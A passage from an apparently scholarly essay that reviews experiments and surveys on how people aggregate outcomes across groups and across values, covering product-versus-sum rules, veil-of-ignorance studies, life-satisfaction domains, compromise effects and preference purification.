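The product won by a wide margin in every condition. Support for it was highest with the chart that depicts the sum, so the charts can't have produced the result just by illustrating the product.

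The answers without charts are odd, though. When the rules disagreed, 29% of answers went to the third proposal, which neither rule favoured. People also chose the product's proposal more often when the rules disagreed (54%) than when they agreed (42%). Someone following the product should choose it about equally often in both cases. One possible explanation is that three identical numbers are easy to spot and look fair, much like Chernev's phones with equal ratings. This can't fully explain the results, because Moore and colleagues saw the same trend when they drew outcomes at random from 1 to 101, where equal numbers are rare.

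### Which rule the answers support

With only three possible outcomes, the sum and the product rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one is (51, 51, 51) and the other is some arrangement of (1, 101, 101). The main result therefore rests on very few distinct choices. The square-root rule also ranks the equal proposal higher, as does any rule in the family with an exponent below about 0.53. So the answers suggest fairly strong concavity, but they don't distinguish the product from these other rules.

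Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that takes the average outcome and subtracts a penalty for gaps between groups. People favoured the product rule's proposal wherever the two rules disagreed. But with a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3 (out of 1), the rules never disagreed in the main scenarios, so those scenarios can't distinguish multiplying from averaging with a moderate penalty.

At a weight of 0.1, the number of answers on which the rules disagreed fell from 216 to 96. This is surprising, because (51, 51, 51) and (1, 101, 101) only tie at a weight of 0.2. The 120 answers on which the rules no longer disagreed seem to come from scenarios where two proposals had the same sum, such as (51, 51, 51) and (1, 51, 101). If so, fewer than half of the 216 answers tested whether people would accept a lower total for a more even outcome.

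People also preferred the product to the minimum. In the main scenarios, however, ranking proposals by the product gives the same order as comparing the worst-off groups first and breaking ties by the next worst-off. The two rules can give different rankings only in the random scenarios. For example, (5, 48, 53) has a much higher product than (6, 7, 8) but a lower minimum.

### The wording and the floor

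Someone might think (1, 101, 101) is the better policy and still not call it a compromise, since one group gets almost nothing. The instructions for the language models that took the same test went further, with a statement that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes to "best balance the desires of the group". Asking which proposal the department should adopt would better test what people value.

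The low outcomes were also very close to zero, where the product is most sensitive. If every group got 30 more, the proposals would be (81, 81, 81) and (31, 131, 131). The gaps between groups would be the same, but the lopsided proposal would have a slightly higher product (531,991 against 531,441). The experiment can't show whether people dislike the gaps themselves or only dislike leaving a group with almost nothing.

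Moore and colleagues call the product a "contractualist" rule because of its roots in bargaining. But people may consider an outcome immoral even if bargaining theory counts it as rational. Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two such outcomes in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*. Over 80% judged one immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral.

### How often the choice of rule matters

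Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets. The rules disagreed in 0.7% of comparisons based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and in 1% of those based on ratings of everyday conduct by different demographic groups. The third dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, lists the values that bear on a dilemma, such as a duty to help a friend and someone else's right not to be deceived. Moore and colleagues report 15% disagreement for it, but their counts (1,521 of 98,694) come to 1.5%. They describe all these figures as rough estimates because the results depend heavily on how one turns the data into scores.

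The models tested are now mainly of historical interest. Without a description of either rule, GPT-4 chose the proposal with the largest product in 63 of the 72 cases where the rules gave different answers, and never chose the one with the largest sum. When the same proposal had both the largest product and the largest sum, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 cases, no better than chance. Claude 3 Opus did much the same. GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when asked for it directly, so it wasn't simply unable to do the arithmetic. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) has since tested models on a harder problem, dividing indivisible goods among people who value them differently.

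### Choosing principles without knowing one's place

Participants in the health department study had nothing to gain from any proposal, which encouraged impartiality. Another way to encourage it is the "veil of ignorance", where people choose a rule for dividing things before they know which share will be theirs. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people behind the veil would maximise average utility, while the philosopher John Rawls argued that they would make the worst-off as well off as possible, a rule known as maximin.

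Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested this and found that people overwhelmingly preferred a third principle, which maximises average income provided that nobody falls below a set floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the wider project, in which groups of students in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed the principles and chose one. In most sessions, the students then received randomly assigned incomes from a distribution that fitted their principle. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78% chose the highest average with a floor, ten groups chose the highest average with no floor, and one group chose the highest possible floor.

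Students had mostly rated the floor principle highest before their discussions, so group pressure probably doesn't explain its popularity. The list of options might explain it, because two of the four principles were the pure ones and the floor principle is a natural compromise between them. The experiments didn't test whether it would be as popular on a different list.

The students' reasons suggest that they wanted to prevent hardship more than to even out incomes. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care." The average floor at the three North American sites ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 a year, just above the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. In Poland it was about $19,700.

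A floor could also explain the answers about the health department, since any floor between 1 and 51 rules out (1, 101, 101). An experimenter could separate the two explanations by offering (75, 75, 75) and (25, 125, 125). The equal proposal has the higher product, 421,875 against 390,625, but someone who wanted the highest total that gave every group at least 20 would choose the other one.

Other experiments also found support for high totals. In *Decisions behind the veil*, Bruner found wide support for both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, with utilitarianism taking priority. *Comparison of Frames for Choosing a Social Welfare Function* reports that maximising the total was generally competitive with maximin when people allocated consumer goods. Putting people behind a veil, instead of asking them to judge as outsiders, did not increase support for maximin when the goods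 were of minor value.

In five studies with 2,508 participants, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that helped a group with harvesting (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). People behind the veil prioritised the worst-off more often than people who knew their position. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the veil can make maximin more popular without making it the usual choice. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers point out that they studied only one use of AI and that results might vary across cultures.

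A choice behind the veil can also be insurance, since the chooser might end up at the bottom. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* separated this motive from concern for others. People chose more equal distributions behind the veil than in front of it, though only a minority followed maximin. Men chose more equal distributions mostly to insure themselves, while women also valued equality for its own sake. Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, attribute their result to concern for fairness rather than attitudes to risk.

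### Inequality in more than one thing

In these experiments, each person or group received an amount of one thing. Tarroux (2012), in *Appraising two-Dimensional Inequality*, asked 359 economics students in Rennes about two things, crops and rates of malaria. The students judged, as outside observers, whether various changes would improve an island whose four villages differed in both.

| Change | Answers that approved |
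|---|---|
| Move crops to a village with fewer, whatever its health | 87 of 151 (58%) |
| Bring two villages closer together in both crops and health | 170 of 304 (56%) |
| Move crops to a village with fewer and equal health | 147 of 206 (71%) |
| Move crops to a village with fewer and worse health | 145 of 202 (72%) |

Tarroux concludes that most people object more to correlation between disadvantages than to dispersion, meaning the spread of each good. The difference is real but fairly modest, and each student judged only one kind of change, so we can't tell from the data whether any individual held both attitudes. The last two changes also make crops more equal, but they differ from the others in that the village giving up crops is never the sicker one. The results may therefore reflect only that students didn't want to take crops from people in worse health.

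The second change is the most relevant to balance. In one question, a village went from 11 units of crops and 8% malaria to 13 units and 9%, while another went from 16 units and 12% malaria to 14 units and 11%. Both ended up with a more moderate combination. Someone with concave preferences over crops and health should approve of this kind of change, but it won only a slim majority.

Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, measured how much total health people would give up for equality. They asked 337 British adults to divide a budget among three hypothetical people in 26 rounds. A unit of resources produced more years of healthy life for some than for others, so equalising their health usually reduced the total. No participant maximised total health. The median participant's choices corresponded to an exponent r of about −2.2, and roughly three-quarters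 of participants showed more aversion to inequality than the product rule implies.

These participants look much more averse to inequality than the students who chose principles of justice. The stakes may explain part of the difference. Maximising the total would usually have meant giving everything to one person, and anyone who received no resources had no years of healthy life. As with the health department, the results may partly reflect a refusal to leave anyone with nothing.

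Participants later learned each person's income. One argument for giving the poor more health, even if poverty didn't make them ill, is that it can compensate them for having less money. On average, participants gave the poorest person 35% of the health and the richest 31%. While 23% of participants gave significantly more to the poorest, 72% did not discriminate significantly by income. Telling participants that low income caused the differences in health had no effect on average. Robson and colleagues note that someone who strongly wants equal health has little room to favour the poor, so the small effect of income doesn't necessarily mean that participants were indifferent to it.

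Someone who equalises health between people regardless of their incomes is judging health separately from everything else. They may have no view on how health and income should combine within one person's life.

### From persons to values

A rule can favor fairness between people without favoring balance between values, and vice versa. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a score for pay and a score for free time. One rule adds each person's two scores and multiplies the totals, which favors equality between Ann and Ben. Another takes the geometric mean of each person's scores and adds the results, which favors a balance between each person's pay and free time.

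| Ann | Ben | Fair between people | Balanced within lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 60) | (60, 60) | 14,400 | 120 |
| (95, 35) | (35, 95) | 16,900 | 115.3 |
| (90, 90) | (35, 35) | 12,600 | 125 |

The rule that is fair between people ranks the three outcomes in the opposite order from the rule that values balance within lives. It puts the outcome with two lopsided lives first instead of last.

There is also a moral reason to distinguish compromises between values from compromises between groups. If Ann works long hours for high pay, she gives up the time and gets the money herself. If one group gets 1 so that two others can get 101, the first group loses out for other people's benefit and can reasonably complain. When a value is neglected, nobody has a complaint unless they care about that value. Rawls criticised utilitarianism for a similar mistake in the other direction. According to *Avoiding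 risks behind the veil of ignorance*, he thought it wrong to distribute benefits across people using the principles for distributing them over one person's life.

Neither side of the dispute about the veil of ignorance settles how to treat balance across values. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, Harsanyi worked with each person's overall utility, while Rawls applied maximin only to "primary goods", the basic things anyone needs. Harsanyi's rule starts after each person's goods have been combined into one number, so it leaves open whether that number should be higher when the goods are balanced.

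Concern about correlated disadvantages can favour lopsided lives, which are good in one respect and bad in another. For example, suppose half the people in one society are rich and healthy and the other half are poor and ill, while everyone in a second society is either rich and ill or poor and healthy. A correlation-averse person choosing behind a veil of ignorance would pick the second society.

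Fairness between people would support balance between values if different people cared about different values. If three equal groups cared only about health, wealth and freedom respectively, an outcome of (51, 51, 51) across the values would also be (51, 51, 51) across the groups, so the findings about the health department would apply. The weight on each value would then depend on how many people cared about it. If everyone cared about all three values and added them up, fairness would give no reason to balance them.

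Someone unsure how much each value matters could also treat the values as parties to a negotiation, as some philosophers suggest doing with rival moral theories. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas can combine one person's conflicting preferences, but that the assumptions behind them may not hold in that case.

The simplest way to test whether the findings about groups extend to values would be to give the same participants the same numbers twice, once as gains for three groups and once as gains in one person's health, income and freedom. If they chose (51, 51, 51) as readily for one person as for three groups, the evidence about groups would also be some evidence about values. It would again be difficult to put health, income and freedom on a common scale.

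## Surveys of life satisfaction and its parts

The experiments on groups do not show how health, income and freedom combine within one person's life. Surveys address this by asking people how satisfied they are with each part of their life and with their life as a whole. If balance matters, someone who rates both their health and their job at 70 out of 100 should be more satisfied overall than someone who rates one at 90 and the other at 50.

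### Fitting a formula to satisfaction

In 2006 the economist Mariano Rojas used a Mexican survey to compare several formulas for combining people's ratings of parts of their lives. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, the 2001 survey covered 1,535 people and seven domains: health, economic situation, job, family, friendship, personal life and community. Among the 579 people included in this calculation, the sum of the seven ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with life satisfaction, so it accounted for only about 11% of the variation.

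Rojas tried a weighted sum, two formulas that used logarithms, and a more flexible one. The flexible formula belongs to the family of rules described at the start, but has a second exponent, d:

life satisfaction = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(d/r)

The new exponent, d, determines how much satisfaction rises when every domain improves together, and only r affects how much balance matters. If r is 1 and d is ½, each improvement adds less than the one before, but two people with the same weighted sum are equally satisfied, no matter how uneven their lives are.

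The weighted sum fitted about as well as the other formulas. Rojas still preferred the flexible formula for understanding life satisfaction, as opposed to predicting it, because a weighted sum can't represent one domain mattering more when another goes badly. That is a fair reason to use the flexible formula, but it isn't evidence that balance matters.

The result isn't strong evidence against balance either, because the formulas give similar predictions for most people. For someone with ratings of 60 and 90, the average is 75 and the geometric mean is 73.5. The Mexican question about life satisfaction had seven answers, about 17 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100, so a difference of 1.5 points would be very hard to detect. People with one very low rating would be more informative, but a general survey may include few of them.

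*Using non-linear models for a complexity approach to psychological well-being* reported a clearer departure from a simple sum of satisfaction with each domain. In a sample of 968 Catalan adolescents, a model that let the domains strengthen or weaken each other's effects predicted life satisfaction better than a linear one. The same team then surveyed a larger group of Catalan pupils aged 11 to 17 and found that much of the apparent curvature in the relationship came from the rating scale.

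### How a rating scale can bend a straight line

The 4,670 pupils in the larger analysis rated their lives, and ten aspects of them, from 0 to 10. Many rated their life as a whole at 10, and some might have answered higher if the scale had allowed it. To show the effect of this limit, the researchers simulated data in which satisfaction rose in a straight line with a slope of 0.25, then recorded every answer above 10 as 10. An ordinary regression gave a slope of 0.17 and strong but false evidence of diminishing returns. A method that allowed for the limit gave a slope of 0.23 and no significant curvature.

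The pupils' real answers also showed diminishing returns on one group of domains under ordinary regression, but these disappeared once the researchers allowed for the cut-off. Rojas's formula fitted better than the weighted sum before this correction but worse after it.

The model that fitted best, with or without the correction, included squares and products of the domain ratings. After the correction, it implied that each further gain in satisfaction with security or relationships mattered more than the last, which is the opposite of diminishing value. It also implied some complementarity, because satisfaction with health, living standards and achievements counted for more among pupils who were satisfied with their knowledge and leisure. This effect was small, at 0.05 on a standardised scale where the main effects were about 0.3.

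Even the increasing returns could come from the scale, because the domain ratings also stop at 10. Suppose the pupils who rated their relationships at 10 would have answered 10, 12 or 14 on a longer scale, with an average of 12. The step from 9 to 10 is then really a step of 3 points on average, and it will seem to have three times the usual effect. The limit on the domain ratings can therefore hide real diminishing returns. The researchers corrected only for the limit on the overall rating, which has the opposite effect of making returns seem to diminish.

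Rojas argues that well-being itself may have an upper limit, partly because the nervous system can respond only so much. If so, some of the flattening near 10 is real, and the correction removes it. The pupils' answers fitted the corrected model better, but one survey of adolescents can't settle whether any of the flattening is real.

The results also depend on whether the steps between scores are equal. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) describes the WELLBY, a measure that weights each year of life by the person's life-satisfaction score and so treats every point as equally valuable. If the step from 3 to 4 is bigger than the step from 8 to 9, a regression on raw scores can get complementarity wrong, because rescaling can add or remove an interaction, as when taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The rate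 at which one domain makes up for another doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores, so it is a better guide to balance than whether a product term is significant.

### People who give even answers

Before their analysis, the researchers in Catalonia removed 199 pupils who had given the same answer to all 11 questions. This was sensible, since many of them had probably not read the questions, but their answers were also the most balanced in the sample. A survey can't easily distinguish someone whose life goes equally well in every respect from someone who ticks the same box throughout. Some people also use the whole scale while others stay near one point, so uneven ratings may reflect how a person answers surveys more than how their life is going.

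An overall life-satisfaction score can mean different things to different people. *Self Evaluation Processes in Life Satisfaction* (2010) had to separate respondents into two groups because their scores were not equivalent measures. Older people were at least as satisfied as younger ones in the group who felt relatively in control of their work, income and standard of living, but substantially less satisfied in the group who felt less control. Pooling such groups may produce a curve that describes neither.

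Overall satisfaction can also affect how people rate the parts of their lives. A cheerful person may rate every part highly, and ratings near the top of a scale have little room to differ. Satisfied people would then give more even ratings even if nobody benefited from balance, so researchers at least need to compare people with the same average rating.

### Balanced satisfaction of needs

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, holds that people need autonomy (a sense of choosing what they do), competence and relatedness (close ties with others). In 2006 the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec tested whether it matters how evenly people satisfy these needs. *Well-being*, a follow-up study of physical activity, reports that balance in the 2006 work predicted differences in well-being beyond what each need contributed separately. Sheldon and Niemiec's test addresses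 the question of balance more directly than Rojas's, but researchers still debate whether the needs simply add up or balance among them also matters.

The difficulty is in the score for balance. Sheldon and Niemiec add up the gaps between the ratings for each pair of the three needs, so a small total means a balanced life. The table shows this total for four imaginary people who rated each need from 1 to 7.

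| Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Total | Sum of gaps | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 7, 4, 4 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 6, 6, 3 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 15 | 8 | 3 |

Suppose well-being depends only on the total and the lowest rating. The person with three fives will still do best, and a researcher who looks only at totals and gaps will conclude that balance matters. Comparing the second and third people would help separate the explanations, because they have the same total and the same gaps. They should be equally well off if evenness itself matters, but the second should be better off if the lowest rating matters.

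A sum of square roots also ranks the person with three fives first, so diminishing value on each need could explain the result too. The choice of aggregation rule depends on which explanation is right. If only very low levels do harm, setting a minimum for each need would capture most of what matters, and there would be little reason to prefer 6, 6, 6 to 7, 6, 5.

Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary?*, looked directly at low levels of need satisfaction. They used necessary condition analysis, which checks whether high scores on an outcome are missing among people who score low on a supposed requirement. They applied it to needs at work in a survey of 550 people in Germany and another of 417 people in Britain and the United States, who were questioned more than once. Both surveys generally supported the idea that satisfying these needs is necessary for motivation,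 vigour and life satisfaction. Low need satisfaction limited intrinsic motivation and vigour the most.

This fits the view that a serious lack in one area limits people's well-being whatever else they have. But people who lack autonomy at work often lack competence and relatedness as well. If hardly anyone scores very low on one need and very high on the other two, high well-being will be rare among people with a low score even if the needs' effects simply add up.

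### Choosing between lives

Even a perfect formula for life satisfaction might not describe what people want. *Would you choose to be happy* gives the example of someone who is financially secure but unhappy. More income might do little for this person's happiness, yet they might still care more about getting richer than about getting happier. The study therefore asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives that were high in one respect and low in another. Most chose the happier life, and health was by far the most important of the alternatives to happiness. Like the trolley problem, though, the survey offered no balanced option, because each choice set one strength against another.

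Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012; final version 2014) compared many more aspects of life in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They listed 136 and analysed choices by 4,608 American adults. Each choice was between two options that differed on two, three, four or six aspects, with differences described as "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher. In personal choices, people gave the most weight to the well-being of themselves and their family, followed by their family's happiness and their own health. They gave the least weight to power over others and social status. When people voted on policies for the whole nation, freedom of choice rose from ninth place to first, so the weights depended partly on whether people were choosing for themselves or for everyone.

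The survey measured how much each aspect mattered at people's current levels. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that small changes add up, with no complementarity between aspects, which made the questions manageable but ruled out a test for balance. They explain that if people's indifference curves are convex, a larger change that lowers the weighted sum always leaves them worse off, but one that raises it can leave them better or worse off. In the example from the start, someone who has job A (60, 60) and follows the product rule would give pay and free time equal weight in this survey. Moving to job B (95, 35) would raise the average from 60 to 65 but leave the person worse off.

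One result does look like a preference for spreading improvements across several aspects of life. When Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much each label counted, "slightly higher" had 75% of the effect of "much higher", and "somewhat higher" had 83%. For aspects of equal importance, two slight improvements would therefore count 1.5 times as much as one large one. But people may have paid little attention to the labels. In early tests, the researchers suspected that some people facing long lists would choose whichever option was better on more aspects, so they gave each option the same number of advantages in the longer comparisons. The labels also described only differences between the options, so nobody could tell whether the resulting life would be balanced.

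The successor survey, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), collected more than a million choices over 126 aspects from 3,358 people, along with ratings of their current levels of those aspects. Another version of the paper reports over half a million choices by 896 people. Respondents most valued family well-being, financial security and health, ahead of abstract aims such as happiness and life satisfaction. This is a further reason not to treat life satisfaction as a summary of everything people want.

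Preferences differed widely within demographic groups, and Benjamin and colleagues found that how much people already had of each thing explained a significant part of the variation. If people who have less of something want more of it, that would be some of the best evidence for a concave rule over values. But people also tend to acquire what they care about, so those who value friendship most may already have the most friends. That would weaken or reverse the pattern even if each person's preferences were concave. Following the same people as their circumstances change would help separate these two effects.

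### How much people want in an ideal life

People might also want only a moderate amount of each good thing, even if they could have more without giving anything up. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 to 100. A second study had a final sample of 5,650 people in 27 countries and regions. The average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness.

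Ideals were lower in places strongly influenced by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism. In the second study, they averaged 72 there and 78 elsewhere. People in some cultures tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, but Hornsey and colleagues give good reasons to think this doesn't explain the difference. Ideals for society as a whole, rated on the same kind of scale, did not differ reliably between the two groups. People also wrote in how long they would want to live, with no upper limit. Even with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median answer was 100 years in the places influenced by these traditions and 150 elsewhere.

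These arguments concern the difference between cultures. The wording could still partly explain the general preference for 70 to 80, because some people may have turned down the maximum when they imagined losing something else. A score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", which would rule out grieving for a friend, and "absolute freedom" may have suggested a life without obligations.

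Taken at face value, the answers show satiation, which is different from a preference for balance. Someone whose ideal level of freedom is 75 would be worse off at 100, but every rule in the family described at the start gives a higher score for more freedom, however small the gain. The survey also asked about each good separately, so nobody had to say how much health they would give up for more freedom. A person whose ideal is 75 for every good could still prefer an uneven mix to a balanced one if they couldn't have that ideal.

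### Balance by design

The Human Development Index rewards balance because its designers decided it should. UNDP switched the index to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another. UNDP also noted that a 1% fall in the life expectancy score would now have the same effect as a 1% fall in the education or income score.

Any exponent below 1 would serve the aim of limiting how far one dimension can make up for another. Only the product gives equal percentage changes equal effects, but the size of a 1% change depends on where each scale starts. UNDP starts life expectancy at 20 years, so for a country at 70 years, 1% of the score is half a year of life. If the scale started at zero, it would be 0.7 years. Rojas found that a plain sum fitted Mexican life satisfaction equally well. This doesn't refute UNDP's choice, because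 UNDP was deciding what kind of progress to reward, and people's satisfaction with their own lives is only one consideration in that.

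## Telling a stable preference from an effect of the options on offer

UNDP could decide to reward balanced development without appealing to people's preferences. But anyone who justifies the rule by those preferences has to infer them from choices, which can change with the options on offer. Suppose a shopper picks the cheap X-370 over the 3000i when those are the only two cameras, but picks the 3000i when the expensive 7000i is also available. The camera experiment compared groups, so it couldn't identify individual shoppers who would switch like this. But adding the 7000i raised the 3000i's share of all choices by 7 points, which suggests that at least 7% of people would switch, although chance could produce a difference that small.

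When someone makes conflicting choices from two sets of options, the choices alone don't show which one reflects a stable preference. Researchers have tried measuring the effect of the options on offer and subtracting it. They have also tried showing people their conflicting choices and letting them reconsider.

### Estimating the pull of the middle

*Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) measured the pull toward middle options in a common type of experiment on risk. The 550 participants filled in price lists, each of which compared one gamble with seven sure amounts of money. For example, one gamble gave a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, worth $55 on average, and the sure amounts ran from $57 down to $53.60. Participants marked the row where they would switch from the sure amount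 to the gamble. Someone who still prefers a sure amount slightly below $55 is risk averse.

Beauchamp and colleagues kept the top and bottom rows the same for everyone but varied the five amounts in between. A person who always switched in the middle looked risk seeking when these amounts were bunched near $57, which put the middle row above $55, but risk averse when they were bunched near $53.60. Each participant saw only one of five versions, across 64 lists that covered gains, losses and mixtures of the two. Some of the choices about gains had a chance of being paid out, and the rest were hypothetical.

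The analysis used prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people value gains and losses separately. The value of a gain of x dollars is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, every dollar counts the same. With a higher γ, each extra dollar gained adds less. Another number, λ, is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain.

When the analysis did not account for the menu, λ was 1.75 on one version of the lists and 1.06 on another, so a researcher who had used only one of them would have reported either clear loss aversion or almost none, depending on the version. The curvature for losses also changed sign, with each extra dollar lost seeming to hurt more than the last on one version and less on another.

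Beauchamp and colleagues then added a term for the row. In the corrected model, a participant takes the sure amount in row i when

(utility of the sure amount − utility of the gamble) ÷ σ + cᵢ > random error

Here σ sets how much utility matters relative to everything else. The term cᵢ is positive near the top of the list and negative near the bottom, which draws the switch towards the middle. We can separate this pull from a real attitude to risk by comparing versions of the list. Someone with a fixed attitude would switch at the same dollar amount on every version, while someone drawn to the middle would switch at the same row.

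The table shows how much each estimate changed from the version with amounts bunched farthest from zero to the version with amounts bunched nearest to it, assuming that the estimate changed by the same amount at each step between versions.

| Estimate | Change when ignoring the menu | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for gains (γ) | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Curvature for losses (γ) | +0.25 | −0.13 |
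| Loss aversion (λ) | −0.59 | −0.21 |

After the correction, neither change in curvature was statistically significant. About a third of the change in loss aversion remained, significant only at the 10% level. This is a clear improvement, but the corrected estimates are less precise. The margin of error around the 0.04 for gains is wide enough to include the original 0.16, so the correction may have worked less well than it appears to have from the table.

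Removing the menu effect increased the apparent concavity. With all the versions pooled, the estimate of γ for gains rose from 0.36 to 0.45, so the tendency to choose middle options had made the curvature look smaller than it was. A similar correction could weaken or strengthen a measured preference for balance.

The same method could separate a taste for balance from a pull towards the middle. An experimenter would vary the menus so that the most balanced option was sometimes in the middle and sometimes at one end, then estimate the exponent r together with a bonus for being in the middle. Where the dimensions share a scale, the model would also need a bonus for matching numbers. Beauchamp and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate this pull without deliberately shifting the lists, as long as switching in the middle implies a different attitude to risk on different lists. The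 middle options in the war dilemma implied different trade-offs in different scenarios, so the existing answers might already be usable.

The correction can't show that the pull is a mistake, because the model assumes that the pull isn't part of what people want. It may be better to avoid the pull altogether, and Beauchamp and colleagues suggest testing lists with the rows in random order. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which measures AI models' attitudes to risk, goes further and presents each row as a separate decision, so that the range of options can't serve as a reference. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI agent could show its user a price list to find out how much risk the user will accept. Without some correction, the layout of the list would affect the agent's estimate.

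### Letting people think again

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. Under one rule, if you pick an option from a set of three, you also pick it when one of the other two is no longer available. The shopper breaks this rule, which 83% of participants wanted. Only 12% wanted a deliberately absurd rule that required the reverse.

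The participants then chose between lotteries, and 38% of those who had accepted the sensible rule broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 78% of the 63 conflicts and dropped the rule in 2%.

This suggests that many people regard menu effects as mistakes, but it provides little evidence about the compromise effect. Three of the four questions about this rule tested the attraction effect. The fourth was meant to test the compromise effect and produced only 11 conflicts. People resolved eight of these by changing their lotteries and left three alone. In another version of the experiment, where refusing a rule cost a dollar, people resolved only four of 12 conflicts and left seven alone.

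Nielsen and Rehbeck's question also differs from a standard test, which adds an option at one end of the range. Their original lotteries were a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10, and the added one, according to their appendix, was a 30% chance of $8, which falls in the middle. Their counts also don't show which choice people changed. The shopper could become consistent by taking either the X-370 or the 3000i both times, and only settling on the X-370 would suggest that choosing the middle camera was the mistake.

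*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), a larger replication, tested the same rule online with 451 Americans and found a much weaker tendency to revise. On average, people who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the absurd rule. By the same measure, the original experiment's figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants had accepted the absurd rule, so many of them probably didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

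How the researcher presents the rules may also matter. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret, and let everyone revise their choices whether or not they had accepted a rule. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They did not test the rule about adding options, so their result doesn't directly contradict the other two. But it suggests that an experimenter can influence what people endorse on reflection, just as a menu can influence what they choose.

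Revising a choice to fit a rule isn't always a sign of insight, either. In a separate online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck on a different rule, people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices to fit the rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). People who scored above average did each about equally often. Some of the lower scorers may have been deferring to the rule.

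In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) also show people their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider, to better measure their attitudes to risk. No experiment seems to have done this for balance between values such as health and income. Crosetto and Gaudeul's experiment also let people revise their choices, but it focused on the attraction effect and didn't show people where their choices were inconsistent.

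### What to recommend to the shopper

Suppose a friend has to buy the shopper a camera and knows only the shopper's two earlier choices. Economists disagree about what such choices reveal, and their answers would lead the friend to buy different cameras.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) relies only on comparisons that hold in all circumstances. Roughly, option A is better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. The shopper has chosen each of the two cheaper cameras when the other was available, so neither is better than the other. The shopper has never chosen the 7000i when either cheaper camera was available, so both are better than the 7000i. The friend should therefore buy one of the cheaper cameras, but the shopper's choices don't show which one.

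This criterion never overrules a choice and doesn't require a theory of why people make mistakes, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept this and allow for refinements, such as ignoring a choice if there is good reason to think the person misunderstood the options. Applied to balance, the criterion might show that someone prefers (50, 50) to (90, 10) on every menu but has no settled preference between (50, 50) and (60, 40). That would be evidence for avoiding very lopsided outcomes, but not for any particular exponent.

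Other economists try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error, an approach critics call preference purification. We can use Beauchamp and colleagues' correction this way if we treat the tendency to choose the middle option as an error. On that view the friend should probably buy the X-370, because neither camera was in the middle when there were only two. But if the shopper learned from the 7000i that $240 was a modest price, the choice from three cameras was better informed, and the friend should buy the 3000i. The recommendation depends on which explanation of the compromise effect is right, and the evidence supports more than one.

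Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this whole approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the shell were removed. If no such preferences exist, there may be no fact about which camera the shopper really wants. The friend should then let the shopper choose, and accept either choice. This is sensible advice when the shopper can choose, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide for another person.

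*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to "structural rationality", the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together. This could explain why the shopper has a reason to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which camera to buy, since always choosing the X-370 and always choosing the 3000i are equally consistent.

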